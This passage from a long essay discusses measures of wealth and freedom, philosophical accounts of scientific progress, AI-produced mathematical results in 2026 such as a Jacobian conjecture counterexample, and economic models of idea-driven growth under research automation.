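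Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, looked for the axiom that led to it. He weakened monotonicity, so that an extra option must not make a set worse but need not make it better, and kept only the half of independence that concerns adding options. The only rankings that then satisfied the axioms were counts up to some ceiling, above which further options make no difference. If the ceiling is one, all sets tie. The counting result therefore depended mostly on the no-choice axiom.

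The count also depends on how people describe their skills. Making candles involves melting down animal fat to get tallow and then dipping wicks in it. If Corby's list counts these as two skills, its total rises to three, the same as Barton's, although nobody in Corby has learned anything. Constructor theory doesn't settle how to count, since Deutsch allows any task to be a network of smaller ones. Splitting up every skill doesn't settle it either, because baking could be ten steps or a thousand, and there is no natural place to stop.

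Growth rates are even less reliable. Suppose the people of Ashby learn to set bones, so their list now matches Barton's. If wealth is the number of items on the list, it has grown by 50 per cent. But if they can do several of these things together, one might count combinations instead. These have risen from three (bread, shoes, or both) to seven, an increase of 133 per cent.

Counting options also ignores how valuable they are. Under the no-choice axiom, a village that can only set bones ranks equal to one that can only make candles. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to the axiom by comparing someone whose only option is to walk home with someone whose only option is to hop home on one leg. He thought it would be absurd to call them equally free.

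Foster discusses a method that does take into account how much the options are worth. One set ranks at least as high as another if, for every preference order the person might have, its best option is at least as good as the other's best. If only one preference order is possible, the method can rank any two sets. As the possible preferences become more varied, it ranks fewer, and if the person might have any preferences, one set ranks above another only when it contains every option in the other, as Barton's contains Ashby's. The method suits menus better than villages because it compares only the best option in each set. Even so, it suggests why Deutsch could not rank Mozart and Rothschild. A complete ranking needs some assumption about how much music is worth compared with banking, and he did not make one.

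### Sen's capability sets

Sen also judged lives by sets of possibilities, for his own reasons. He defined a functioning as something a person values being or doing. Silva-Leander's *Measuring Freedom* gives being literate and riding a bicycle as examples. A life combines many functionings, and a person's capability set contains all the combinations open to them.

Foster imagines a graduate called Jill who becomes a teacher. She would have preferred civil engineering, but her society considers it unsuitable for women and has removed it from her choices. Someone who looked only at her job and salary would miss that her capability set is smaller than that of a woman who could have been an engineer and chose to teach.

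Sen's sets and Deutsch's both contain things people could do, whether or not they ever do them. But Deutsch wanted a definition that would not depend on human concerns, and his sets include every transformation, however pointless. Sen counts only what people value and have reason to value. He also considers people one at a time. The person sleeping on the street in Oxford has a very small capability set, even though England as a whole can build and heat a room.

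Capability sets can't be reduced to a single number just by leaving out worthless options, since two sets can still overlap as Barton's and Corby's do. They are also hard to observe. A statistician can record that Jill teaches, but can't so easily record what else she could have done. Silva-Leander writes that a methodological problem has kept the capability approach from being put fully into practice. The Human Development Index, to which Sen contributed, avoids this problem by measuring mostly what people have achieved.

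### Counting solutions

In *Capitalism Redefined*, the entrepreneur Nick Hanauer and the economist Eric Beinhocker propose a measure closer in spirit to Deutsch's definition. They define prosperity as the accumulation of solutions to human problems, and growth as the rate at which new solutions become available. They ask the reader to imagine having a typical American household's income of $38,001 while living among the Yanomami, an isolated people of the Brazilian rainforest whose standard of living anthropologists put at about $90 a year. The reader would easily be the richest person in the village, but could not buy antibiotics or air conditioning there at any price.

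The example shows that money is worth little where nobody knows how to make what you need. The measurement that follows is much weaker. Hanauer and Beinhocker say that Americans are over 500 times richer than the Yanomami in dollars, but "hundreds of millions of times more prosperous" in access to solutions. They base this on a count of products, which they put at hundreds or thousands for the Yanomami and tens or even hundreds of billions for Americans. With ranges that wide, the ratio could be anywhere from about ten million to about a billion. The count also has the same faults as the villages', since a new flavour of crisps adds as much to it as a new vaccine. They say that a universal flu vaccine matters more than a crunchier crisp, but they don't say how much more.

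Hanauer and Beinhocker admit that it is "not immediately obvious" how to measure the rate of problem-solving directly. They suggest tracking a "basket of solutions", much as statisticians track a basket of goods to measure inflation. The basket would show how many people have good nutrition, health care, housing and so on, and it would change as new solutions appeared. Tracking access improves on a national list of transformations because it would count the homeless person in Oxford as lacking housing, but it is close to what existing development indicators do. The new part of the proposal is the rate at which solutions appear. Measuring that rate still requires a way to weight the solutions and subtract the problems they cause. Hanauer and Beinhocker give the example of air conditioning, which contributes to global warming.

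### Reddy's defence of GDP

The writer Aashish Reddy thinks GDP is already a good enough measure. He defends it as the best single proxy for a society's capacity to solve problems and satisfy varied preferences. In his view, it measures the means people have, whatever they want to do with them.

Market prices would supply the weights that a count of solutions lacks. Reddy argues that anyone who builds a composite index has to decide how many years of life expectancy a year of schooling is worth, and so presents a disputed moral view as a neutral measurement. He also stresses that growth compounds. After a century, an economy that grows by 1 per cent a year is 2.7 times as large, while one that grows by 3 per cent is 19 times as large and can afford far more of nearly anything its people want.

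However, prices are less neutral than Reddy suggests. GDP treats spending on opera and football alike, but prices depend on who has money, so the wishes of rich people count for more. Reddy acknowledges in a note that GDP reflects the existing distribution of purchasing power. Prices also understate the value of cheap solutions. He notes that if someone would have paid £9 for an umbrella that costs £5, the other £4 of benefit never appears in the accounts.

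Output also differs from capacity. When American national income collapsed after 1929, most of the factories, farms and skills remained, so the set of things Americans were able to make shrank far less than their income did. Reddy's reply, that he relies on sustained growth in real GDP per person and not on any single year, is reasonable. He also says that capacity is not achievement and that a rich society can waste what it has.

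As evidence that the capacity gets used, Reddy points out that people in countries with higher GDP per person live longer and lose fewer children. This compares countries at different levels of GDP, but the studies of changes that Malik reports found a weak link. Reddy's case is therefore stronger over a century than over the ten or twenty years that governments usually care about.

Long-run GDP per person is a better proxy for wealth in Deutsch's sense than a count of solutions, because statisticians can calculate it and it reflects physical resources, such as ovens, as well as knowledge, such as recipes. Including physical resources also makes it a worse guide to knowledge. A country that finds oil and sells it can suddenly do much more than before, and its GDP rises, but its people may have learned nothing new apart from the oil's location.

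## What counts as growth of knowledge

Few people would call it scientific progress when a country discovers where its oil is, even though its knowledge has grown. Philosophers of science disagree about what has to grow for a science to progress. The main candidates are knowledge, closeness to the truth, the number of solved problems, and understanding. Anyone who judges human progress by knowledge has to choose among them, because they lead to different judgments about real cases, including the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026.

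### Four accounts of scientific progress

Alexander Bird's *What Is Scientific Progress?* (2007) gives the simplest account, in which science progresses when scientific knowledge accumulates. Knowledge requires a true belief that is not true merely by accident.

Popper thought that most scientific theories are false, so he needed to explain how one false theory could improve on another. In 1963 he proposed that science progresses by getting closer to the truth. Theory A is closer than theory B if every true statement that follows from B also follows from A, every false statement that follows from A also follows from B, and the two theories don't have exactly the same consequences.

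In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller separately proved that, on this definition, a false theory can never be closer to the truth than another theory. Suppose A and B are both false, A is closer to the truth than B, and a true statement t follows from A but not from B. Since A is false, some false statement f also follows from it. Then "t and f" is false and follows from A, so by the definition it must follow from B. But then t follows from B too, which contradicts the assumption. Suppose instead that a false statement g follows from B but not from A. The statement "either f is false or g is true" is true, because f is false, and it follows from B, because g does. By the definition it must then follow from A. But f also follows from A, and together they imply g, which is again a contradiction. Popper's definition therefore could not rank Newton's theory above Ptolemy's, since both are false.

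Ilkka Niiniluoto and others replaced the definition with measures of distance from the truth. The simplest version lists some questions and counts how many a theory gets wrong. Niiniluoto's own measure also handles theories that leave questions open. Miller objected to this approach. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Ann says it is cold, rainy and windy, which is one mistake, and Bob says it is cold, dry and still, which is three. Now call weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. The true weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Ann's forecast becomes cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, which is three mistakes, while Bob's becomes cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, which is one. As with the candle makers of Corby, the count depends on how people choose to describe things. Niiniluoto accepts that closeness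 to the truth depends on the question and the terms used to ask it.

Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan defined scientific progress without reference to truth. Kuhn held that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a shared framework, and that they have reason to adopt a new framework if it solves more puzzles and keeps most of the old solutions. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan proposed judging a theory by adding up the problems it solves, weighted by importance, and subtracting the difficulties it creates. In his view, a theory solves a problem if it implies roughly the right answer, whether or not the theory is true.

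Finnur Dellsén argued in 2016 that progress is an increase in understanding. On this account, science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world than before. They need not have good evidence for the explanation, or even believe it. Dellsén's main example is Einstein, who in 1905 explained the jiggling of tiny particles in water by the motion of molecules, when some eminent scientists still doubted that atoms existed. Dellsén counts this as progress in 1905, whereas on Bird's account most of the progress came a few years later, when experiments gave scientists good reason to accept the explanation.

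### Luck, usefulness and trivia

Three cases show how far apart these accounts are.

In 1610 Kepler guessed that Mars has two moons, because the Earth has one and Jupiter, as far as anyone knew, had four. When Galileo circulated an anagram announcing a discovery about Saturn, Kepler wrongly decoded it as a message about two moons of Mars. Mars does have two moons, but nobody saw them until 1877.

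In the mid-nineteenth century, many British doctors thought foul air from rotting matter caused cholera. The statistician William Farr found that deaths in London in the epidemic of 1848–49 fell with height above the Thames, as he would expect if bad air gathered near the river. London later built new sewers, partly to get rid of the smell. The sewers also helped keep sewage out of the drinking water, where it had been spreading cholera.

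Lastly, imagine a research team that weighs a million grains of sand from one beach and publishes every weight.

| Account | Kepler's two moons | The foul-air theory | A million grains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (Bird) | No progress until 1877 | Only in knowing which districts were dangerous | Progress |
| Closeness to truth (Niiniluoto) | Progress in 1610 | Depends on the questions listed | A little progress |
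| Problems solved (Laudan) | Some progress in 1610 | Progress | None, if nobody had a problem |
| Understanding (Dellsén) | Almost none | Better predictions, wrong explanation | Almost none |

Bird's account fits the Kepler case best. Bird asks us to imagine a community that forms its beliefs by a worthless method, such as astrology, and happens to get them right. When its members find out that the method is worthless, they drop the beliefs and so have fewer true ones. An account based on truth alone implies that they have gone backwards, though most people would say they have learned something. Dellsén's account allows for luck. If Kepler had stumbled on a correct explanation of why Mars has two moons, that would have counted, but the sequence one, two, four explains nothing.

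Laudan's account handles the foul-air theory most easily, but it overrates the theory. On this account, the doctors were wrong about something important only insofar as later problems exposed the error.

The example of weighing a million grains of sand is a problem for all three accounts. Bird can say that each measurement adds only a tiny amount of knowledge, but a million tiny amounts may add up to more than one great discovery unless important knowledge counts for more. Laudan weights problems by importance, and Dellsén needs some way to decide what counts as "more" of the world, since the team can now predict what a balance will show for each of a million grains. If importance means what people care about or can use, then the standard depends on welfare, which it was supposed to exclude.

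Deutsch would weight knowledge by how much it explains. He told Naval that Newton's theory of gravity contained a constant whose value Newton did not know. Henry Cavendish later measured it, but Deutsch said that Newton's discovery had not been incomplete, because the measurement did not change the explanation. On Bird's account, the measured value was new knowledge about gravity like any other.

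This works for the sand example but is less convincing for the human genome, a list of about three billion letters, each almost as uninteresting as the weight of a grain. The list explains very little by itself, but biologists have used it to explain a great deal, and nobody could have predicted which letters would matter.

Deutsch also rejects the part of Bird's account that excludes luck. He told Naval that people mistakenly think we want knowledge so we can rely on it, and so look for a source that guarantees it. He thinks we want a solution to a problem, and that its source doesn't matter. So he and Bird mean different things when they say that progress is the growth of knowledge.

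### Libraries and lost skills

Bird's account requires knowers, and Dellsén's requires people who grasp an explanation. Popper thought that knowledge could exist in books without either. In an essay he reprinted in *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he imagined a disaster that destroys all our machines and tools, along with everyone's knowledge of how to make and use them, but spares libraries and our ability to learn from them. Popper thought our world might recover after much suffering. If the libraries were destroyed too, he concluded, civilisation would not return for many thousands of years.

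The comparison shows that books hold valuable knowledge that nobody has in their head at the time. But it also leaves people with the ability to learn from books, which includes knowing how to read and what words refer to. Without that ability, the surviving libraries would be useless. Popper could also have considered a version in which the libraries burn but people keep their skills. Farmers, nurses and electricians would go on working, and would presumably write down much of what was lost. So the comparison doesn't show that knowledge in books matters more than knowledge in people.

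In the same essay, Popper discussed a stranger case, in which a computer prints logarithm tables that nobody ever looks at. He said the tables still contain objective knowledge because somebody could understand them. Bird later reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Social Knowing* (2010), he imagined a scientist who publishes a discovery, after which the scientist and all the readers die or forget it. Years later, somebody finds the paper in an index and uses it. Bird argued that science knew the result all along, since anyone who needed it could look it up.

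Unwritten skills can disappear much more easily. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland roughly ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than mainlanders, and archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains from earlier periods but not from later ones. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that the island had too few people to maintain complicated skills.

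In Henrich's model, N people each try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most of them fall short, by an amount that depends on how hard the skill is to copy (α), but a few do better by luck or experiment, depending on how much the results vary (β). If the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail, average skill changes in each generation by

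−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The skill therefore improves only if the group's size, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is five times β, the group must have more than 83 people. If α is seven times β, it must have more than 615. So a harder skill may decline on an island even though the islanders are as intelligent as anyone else and copy the best person they can find.

The model is clear, but the case of Tasmania is disputed. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the range of tools people make depends more on how risky it is to get food in their environment than on population size, so simple tools may have been adequate. Some archaeologists think Tasmanians stopped fishing because other foods yielded more for the same effort. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that people often do not learn in the way the model assumes, and that the evidence linking population to technology is mixed. In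 support of the model, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific island societies with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. It is plausible that small, isolated groups lose skills, but Tasmania alone is weak evidence for it.

The possible loss of knowledge matters to anyone who wants to track its growth, because counting discoveries gives only the gross increase. A society could add to its libraries every year and still lose a skill when the last people who have it retire.

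### A counterexample and its explanation

AI systems have recently produced results that resemble Popper's logarithm tables, except that mathematicians badly wanted them. One concerned the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about maps that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian is a number calculated from the map's rates of change at a point. If it isn't zero there, different inputs close enough to that point give different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the Jacobian is the same nonzero number everywhere, different inputs always give different outputs.

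On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's language model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. It turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

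- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with school arithmetic. For the second input, the last line gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

At first nobody could see why the counterexample worked. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed it the next day on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Over a thousand coefficients in the Jacobian have to vanish, which looked like a "massive miracle", and a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find such a map. But by then others had found a geometric explanation, which Tao worked through.

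The explanation begins by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Conversely, a typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, L₁L₂L₃. Any one of them can be the linear part, with the other two forming the quadratic, so three inputs give the same output. A slight change to the cubic hardly moves its roots, though, and it is still clear which root belongs to the linear part, so inputs close to each other never give the same output. But the inputs form a curved space with too many dimensions. Tao showed that polynomial formulas can straighten a well-chosen three-dimensional slice of it into ordinary three-dimensional space, which gives the counterexample.

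The slice works only if a certain operator has exactly two identical roots. Tao could verify this by calculation but wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains why the formula contains the terms it does, but not the numbers in front of them.

When the discovery counts as progress depends on how progress is defined. On 20 July mathematicians learned that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions, which settled a long-standing problem. On Dellsén's account, the larger gain came later, when people could explain the counterexample, and some of that gain is still to come. The delay was short because the counterexample was small and experts could analyze it.

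### Multiplying very large numbers

Some of the other results take much longer to understand. On 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical papers that an internal model had produced. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average computing per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

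One paper gives a new algorithm for multiplying whole numbers. The method children learn at school takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. An algorithm that David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2021 reduced this to a constant times n log n, and most experts thought nobody could do better. The new algorithm needs about n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε was 2^(−182) in the first version.

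This improvement is useless in practice. For numbers with 10^80 digits, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe, the formula gives a saving of less than one part in 10^54. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called a companion result about another basic algorithm faster only in "some VERY theoretical sense". But Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the improvement enormous, noting that as n grows, it becomes far larger than any of the improvements experts had made since 1971, and that the actual value of ε is irrelevant. The result overturned a common belief about how hard multiplication is, so people trying to prove the old bound optimal can stop.

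Harvey is one of the few people who fully understand the 2021 algorithm. He tried to read the new papers but soon gave up, so he asked Claude Fable to explain the main one and kept asking questions until parts of it made sense. After two weeks of hard work he understood only a small fraction of it, whereas the model could answer questions about the whole paper within minutes. He had not checked the proof and knew of no computer-checked version, but he had seen enough to find the result plausible. He said that most of the OpenAI employees who released the papers did not understand them either.

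The algorithm was public in October, but it is hard to name anyone who knew, in Bird's demanding sense, that it worked. A computer-checked proof would provide good grounds but not understanding. In November, OpenAI published such a proof of a sharper result on the companion algorithm, the Fourier transform. Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked it.

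### Results that nobody understands yet

Mathematicians have been arguing about how much such results are worth. In September, twenty-five Fields Medalists, including Tao, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. When only people could solve famous problems, a solution was a reliable sign of new insight. The signatories fear that this will no longer be true when answers are mass-produced.

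Cohn (2026) says in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that writing down an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". His example comes from a human mathematician, Shinichi Mochizuki, who published a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Other mathematicians have not been able to understand the proof fully, so even if it is correct, it has had little effect on their work. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a proof that a machine can check from one that mathematicians can grasp and use. They think a real solution must be both, and that the two used to go together because nobody could write a very complicated proof without understanding its main ideas.

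Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, replied that some mathematicians, including himself, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds of people. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), pointed to the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. If the classification was progress, a result can count as progress without any one person understanding all of it.

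Nguyen's example supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to, because each part of that classification was written by somebody who understood it. At first, perhaps nobody understood any part of the multiplication algorithm. Cohn's "barely" is too strong, though. Learning that the Jacobian conjecture is false changed what mathematicians tried to prove and gave them the example that they then explained. More recently, Dellsén, Insa Lawler and James Norton have suggested that progress consists in putting people in a position to understand more. On that view, the result counts as progress when it is published, if people can learn from it, and counts for more if it is well written. OpenAI took a similar view in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, where it called a later batch of manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups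 to make sense of them.

### Deutsch on language models

Deutsch does not believe that such systems think. He told Colwell in December 2025, seven months before the Jacobian counterexample, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was nowhere near and that existing language models were not the way to achieve it. He said that the models can appear human-like, but that people also see human qualities in their pets. He has long held that AI research and AGI research are separate. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* lists, among the points of an earlier talk, that progress in AI is not progress in AGI.

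Deutsch gave part of the reasoning in a story he told Naval in 2024. He had attended a lecture about robots that were learning to walk by a process modelled on evolution. They came to walk in ways their makers had not foreseen, and the makers called this creativity. Deutsch wondered what the robots would be doing in a year or two, then realized they would do nothing new "unless the graduate student thinks of it". Naval added that the robots had no problems of their own.

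The mathematics of 2026 is hard to reconcile with this view. Deutsch defines knowledge in terms of transformations and does not require a knower, so the formula for the counterexample and the multiplication algorithm both qualify. Both were new to humans, and nobody could have found them by luck. So by his definition, a language model has helped create knowledge.

He could accept that and still deny that the models create explanations. He says the same about evolution, which put knowledge into the acorn without understanding anything. The counterexample fits that reply fairly well, since it was a bare formula that people had to explain afterwards. The multiplication paper fits it less well, because it contains a long argument for why the algorithm works. Harvey also learned parts of that argument by questioning a model, which answered even fiddly technical questions. He wrote that he would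 tell whether a human colleague had understood something in exactly the same way.

Deutsch might answer that people still chose the problems, as the graduate student did. But his own account of Cavendish counts against making that the test. Cavendish took his problem from Newton's theory, and Deutsch credits him with "tremendous creativity" in solving it. Supervisors often suggest problems to doctoral students, and the students still get credit for their proofs.

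The models may still lack something people have, such as a good sense of which questions are worth asking. A system might be able to prove theorems on request without it, but the lack would matter to Deutsch, who thinks knowledge grows out of problems. He may also be right that language models will not lead to general intelligence. But if he claims they produce no explanations at all, he must explain what Harvey spent two weeks learning from a model.

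## How new ideas raise output per person

Economists who study growth count as an idea anything that lets people make more or better things from the same labour and materials. A recipe, a computer program and a way of running a warehouse all qualify. Economists rarely ask whether anyone understands an idea, so a useful algorithm that a language model wrote and nobody can follow would also qualify. Using this loose definition, they have worked out in detail how the growth of knowledge could be the main reason output per person keeps rising.

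### Why more machines are not enough

An older explanation was that countries grow rich by saving and building machines. In 1956 the economist Robert Solow showed why they can't keep growing richer this way for ever.

Suppose a worker's yearly output is the cube root of the number of machines the worker has. A worker with one machine makes one unit, a worker with eight makes two, and a worker with 27 makes three. Suppose also that people turn 40 per cent of their output into new machines, one per unit, and that a tenth of all machines wear out each year. The worker with one machine adds 0.4 of a machine and loses 0.1, so the stock grows. The worker with eight machines adds 0.8 and loses 0.8, so growth stops. Saving more would raise output per worker, but only until growth stopped again. If people invested 90 per cent of output, that would happen at 27 machines and three units.

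After that, output per worker can rise only if people find better ways of using what they have. In 1957 Solow estimated that American output per hour had doubled between 1909 and 1949, and that extra capital explained only about an eighth of the increase. He attributed the rest to technical change, but his model did not explain where that change came from.

### A design used by ten people and by a thousand

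Paul Romer's 1990 explanation starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. Suppose somebody spends 500 hours working out a better workshop layout that lets each carpenter make one more chair a week. If ten carpenters use the layout, they make ten more chairs a week, and the design took 50 hours of work per user. If a thousand use it, they make a thousand more, and the design took half an hour per user. A better lathe is different because each carpenter needs one.

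Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that income per person depends on machines per person and on the total stock of ideas, rather than ideas per person, because everyone can use the same ideas. For example, a firm can double its output of chairs by building a second workshop with the same tools, the same number of carpenters and the same design. Doubling the physical inputs therefore doubles output, and improving the design as well more than doubles it.

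Romer also saw that this creates a problem for inventors. If competition makes firms pay for each carpenter and each lathe what the last one adds to output, those payments use up all the revenue and leave nothing for the designer. Inventors therefore need a patent, a secret or a head start that lets them charge more than the cost of production.

In Romer's model, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the number of researchers in rich countries had risen enormously but growth had not sped up. He changed one of the model's assumptions to fit this evidence.

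### Jones's model

Let A be the stock of ideas and R the number of researchers. Output per person is A^σ times the share of people who make goods, where σ measures how much ideas matter to production. New ideas arrive according to

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder raising A by 1 per cent becomes as A rises. Romer's model is the case where β is 0 and λ is 1.

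For A to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so R^λ must grow exactly as fast as A^β. If a fixed share of the population does research and the population grows at rate n, then R^λ grows at λn. A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of A = λn/β

growth rate of output per person = σλn/β

Long-run growth is therefore proportional to growth in the number of researchers. If the stock of ideas grows faster than this for a while, the difficulty of finding new ones rises faster than the number of researchers, and growth slows again.

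Jones infers from American data that β is about 3 if λ is 1. With σ also 1 and a population growing by 1 per cent a year, ideas and output per person both grow by a third of a per cent a year. Permanently doubling the share of people doing research would speed up growth for some decades, before it returned to a third of a per cent a year. The stock of ideas would end up about 26 per cent larger than it would have been without the doubling (the cube root of 2 is 1.26).

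If the number of researchers stops growing, the stock of ideas still rises, but more and more slowly. Suppose the stock is growing by 1 per cent a year when the number of researchers levels off. A century later it is 59 per cent larger and growing by 0.25 per cent a year. After three centuries it has slightly more than doubled and is growing by 0.1 per cent a year. If the number of researchers instead falls by 1 per cent a year, the stock of ideas never gets more than 59 per cent above where it started. Jones calls this the "empty planet" outcome, in which living standards stagnate while the population shrinks towards zero. The average woman in high-income countries already has fewer than the 2.1 children needed to keep a population constant without immigration.

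The model applies to the world, or at least to the countries that share ideas. Jones does not think Luxembourg, for example, grows mainly because of its own researchers.

### AI systems as researchers

AI could allow research effort to grow without population growth. If β is 3 and the population is constant, but AI systems raise effective research effort by 9 per cent a year, ideas would grow by 3 per cent a year.

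However, AI systems need chips and electricity, which people have to pay for out of output. Jones accounts for this by assuming that machines do a share α of research tasks and that the number of machines grows in line with output. Each new idea then raises output, which pays for more machines, which help to find the next idea. This feedback offsets some of the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the growth rate of ideas becomes n/(β − α). With n at 1 per cent, the growth rates are as follows.

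| Share of research tasks automated | Growth of ideas if β = 3 | Growth of ideas if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.40% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.48% | 10% |
| 100% | 0.50% | Accelerates without limit |

The effect of AI therefore depends heavily on how fast ideas get harder to find. The table also assumes that people still make all the goods. If machines took over that work too, growth would accelerate without limit even if β were 3, unless how productive ideas could be were itself limited.

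Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare generative AI with three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity while people were installing it but had no direct effect on growth after that. The electric dynamo led to many further innovations, such as new factory layouts, and the microscope made research itself more efficient. They conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, and expect an invention like the microscope to produce a lasting rise in growth. In Jones's model, growth would stay higher only if the invention kept improving, because doubling researchers' efficiency once has the same eventual effect as doubling their number once. Computers and DNA sequencers have been taking over research tasks for decades without speeding up American growth, though growth might have slowed without them.

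The formula n/(β − α) may also give too high a figure, because it assumes that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume instead that every task is essential. If a bakery could mix dough instantly and for free, it still could not sell more bread than its ovens could bake and its vans could deliver. In their model, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. Unlimited free cognitive work, which they take to account for a third of GDP, would raise it by less than 20 per cent.

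They then simulate future growth. If machines keep improving at roughly the pace of the past seventy years, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines improve at every task as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth nears 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts the fastest scenario at 13 per cent by 2040 but predicts at least 30 per cent, expecting automation to come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to these bottlenecks.

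What happened in mathematics in 2026 is hard to reconcile with the slower scenario. But a proof is only one kind of research output, and a new drug still needs years of trials in patients. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test, which is close to Deutsch's point about the graduate student and the walking robots. If AI systems also learned to choose good problems, the slowest remaining tasks would mostly be physical, and the forecast would depend on robots and regulators.

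### Where American growth came from

In Jones's model, all long-run growth in output per person comes from growth in the number of researchers, and so ultimately from population growth. Actual American growth has come mostly from other sources. GDP per person has grown by an average of about 2 per cent a year since the 1950s, which Jones breaks down as follows:

| Source | Percentage points a year |
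|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| More of the population in paid work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people and capital | 0.3 |
| Ideas, from a larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Ideas, from a larger population | 0.3 |
| More capital relative to output | 0 |

New ideas accounted for about half of the growth in US output per person, and education, which mostly spreads existing knowledge, for about a quarter. Better use of people and capital also contributed, mostly because falling discrimination let more women and Black Americans into work that suited their talents.

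Jones calls the breakdown a back-of-the-envelope calculation. He got the 1 percentage point for ideas by subtracting everything else from the total. He then split that point by assuming that σλ/β is a third, so a labour force growing by 1 per cent a year adds 0.33 points and a rising share of researchers adds the other 0.67. He also cites two studies of migration that put σλ/β between 0.7 and 1.3. At 0.9, population growth would account for nearly all of the contribution from ideas. Jones suspects that these studies overstate the effect, because some of what one region gains from migrants may be another region's loss.

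The split matters because everything else in the table has a limit. Americans born in the 1970s spent about twice as long in school as those born in the 1880s, but schooling can't keep getting longer forever. On Jones's figures, growth would eventually fall from 2 per cent a year to 0.3 per cent. That could take a long time, because many more people could become researchers. Perhaps one or two people in a thousand do research worldwide, and women were less than 12 per cent of American inventors in 2016. If the number of researchers trebled as China, India and other countries developed, Jones's model implies that incomes would eventually be about 44 per cent higher.

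### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The evidence for a positive β comes largely from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* defines research productivity as the growth rate of some outcome divided by the number of researchers working on it. If Romer's model were right, research productivity would be constant.

Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for half a century, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell for crop yields, by about 5 per cent a year, and at a similar rate for efforts to reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms they examined.

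"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort across the whole economy by dividing spending on research, software and similar products by the wages of highly educated workers. Effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while productivity growth fell by a factor of less than two. Research productivity, which is productivity growth divided by research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 41. Relihan reports in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management that, by the researchers' calculation, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep GDP per person growing at a constant rate.

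Bloom and colleagues also studied individual products, because looking only at the whole economy could have been misleading. Some economists had argued that as research effort grows, people spread it over more products, so the effort behind each product might stay the same.

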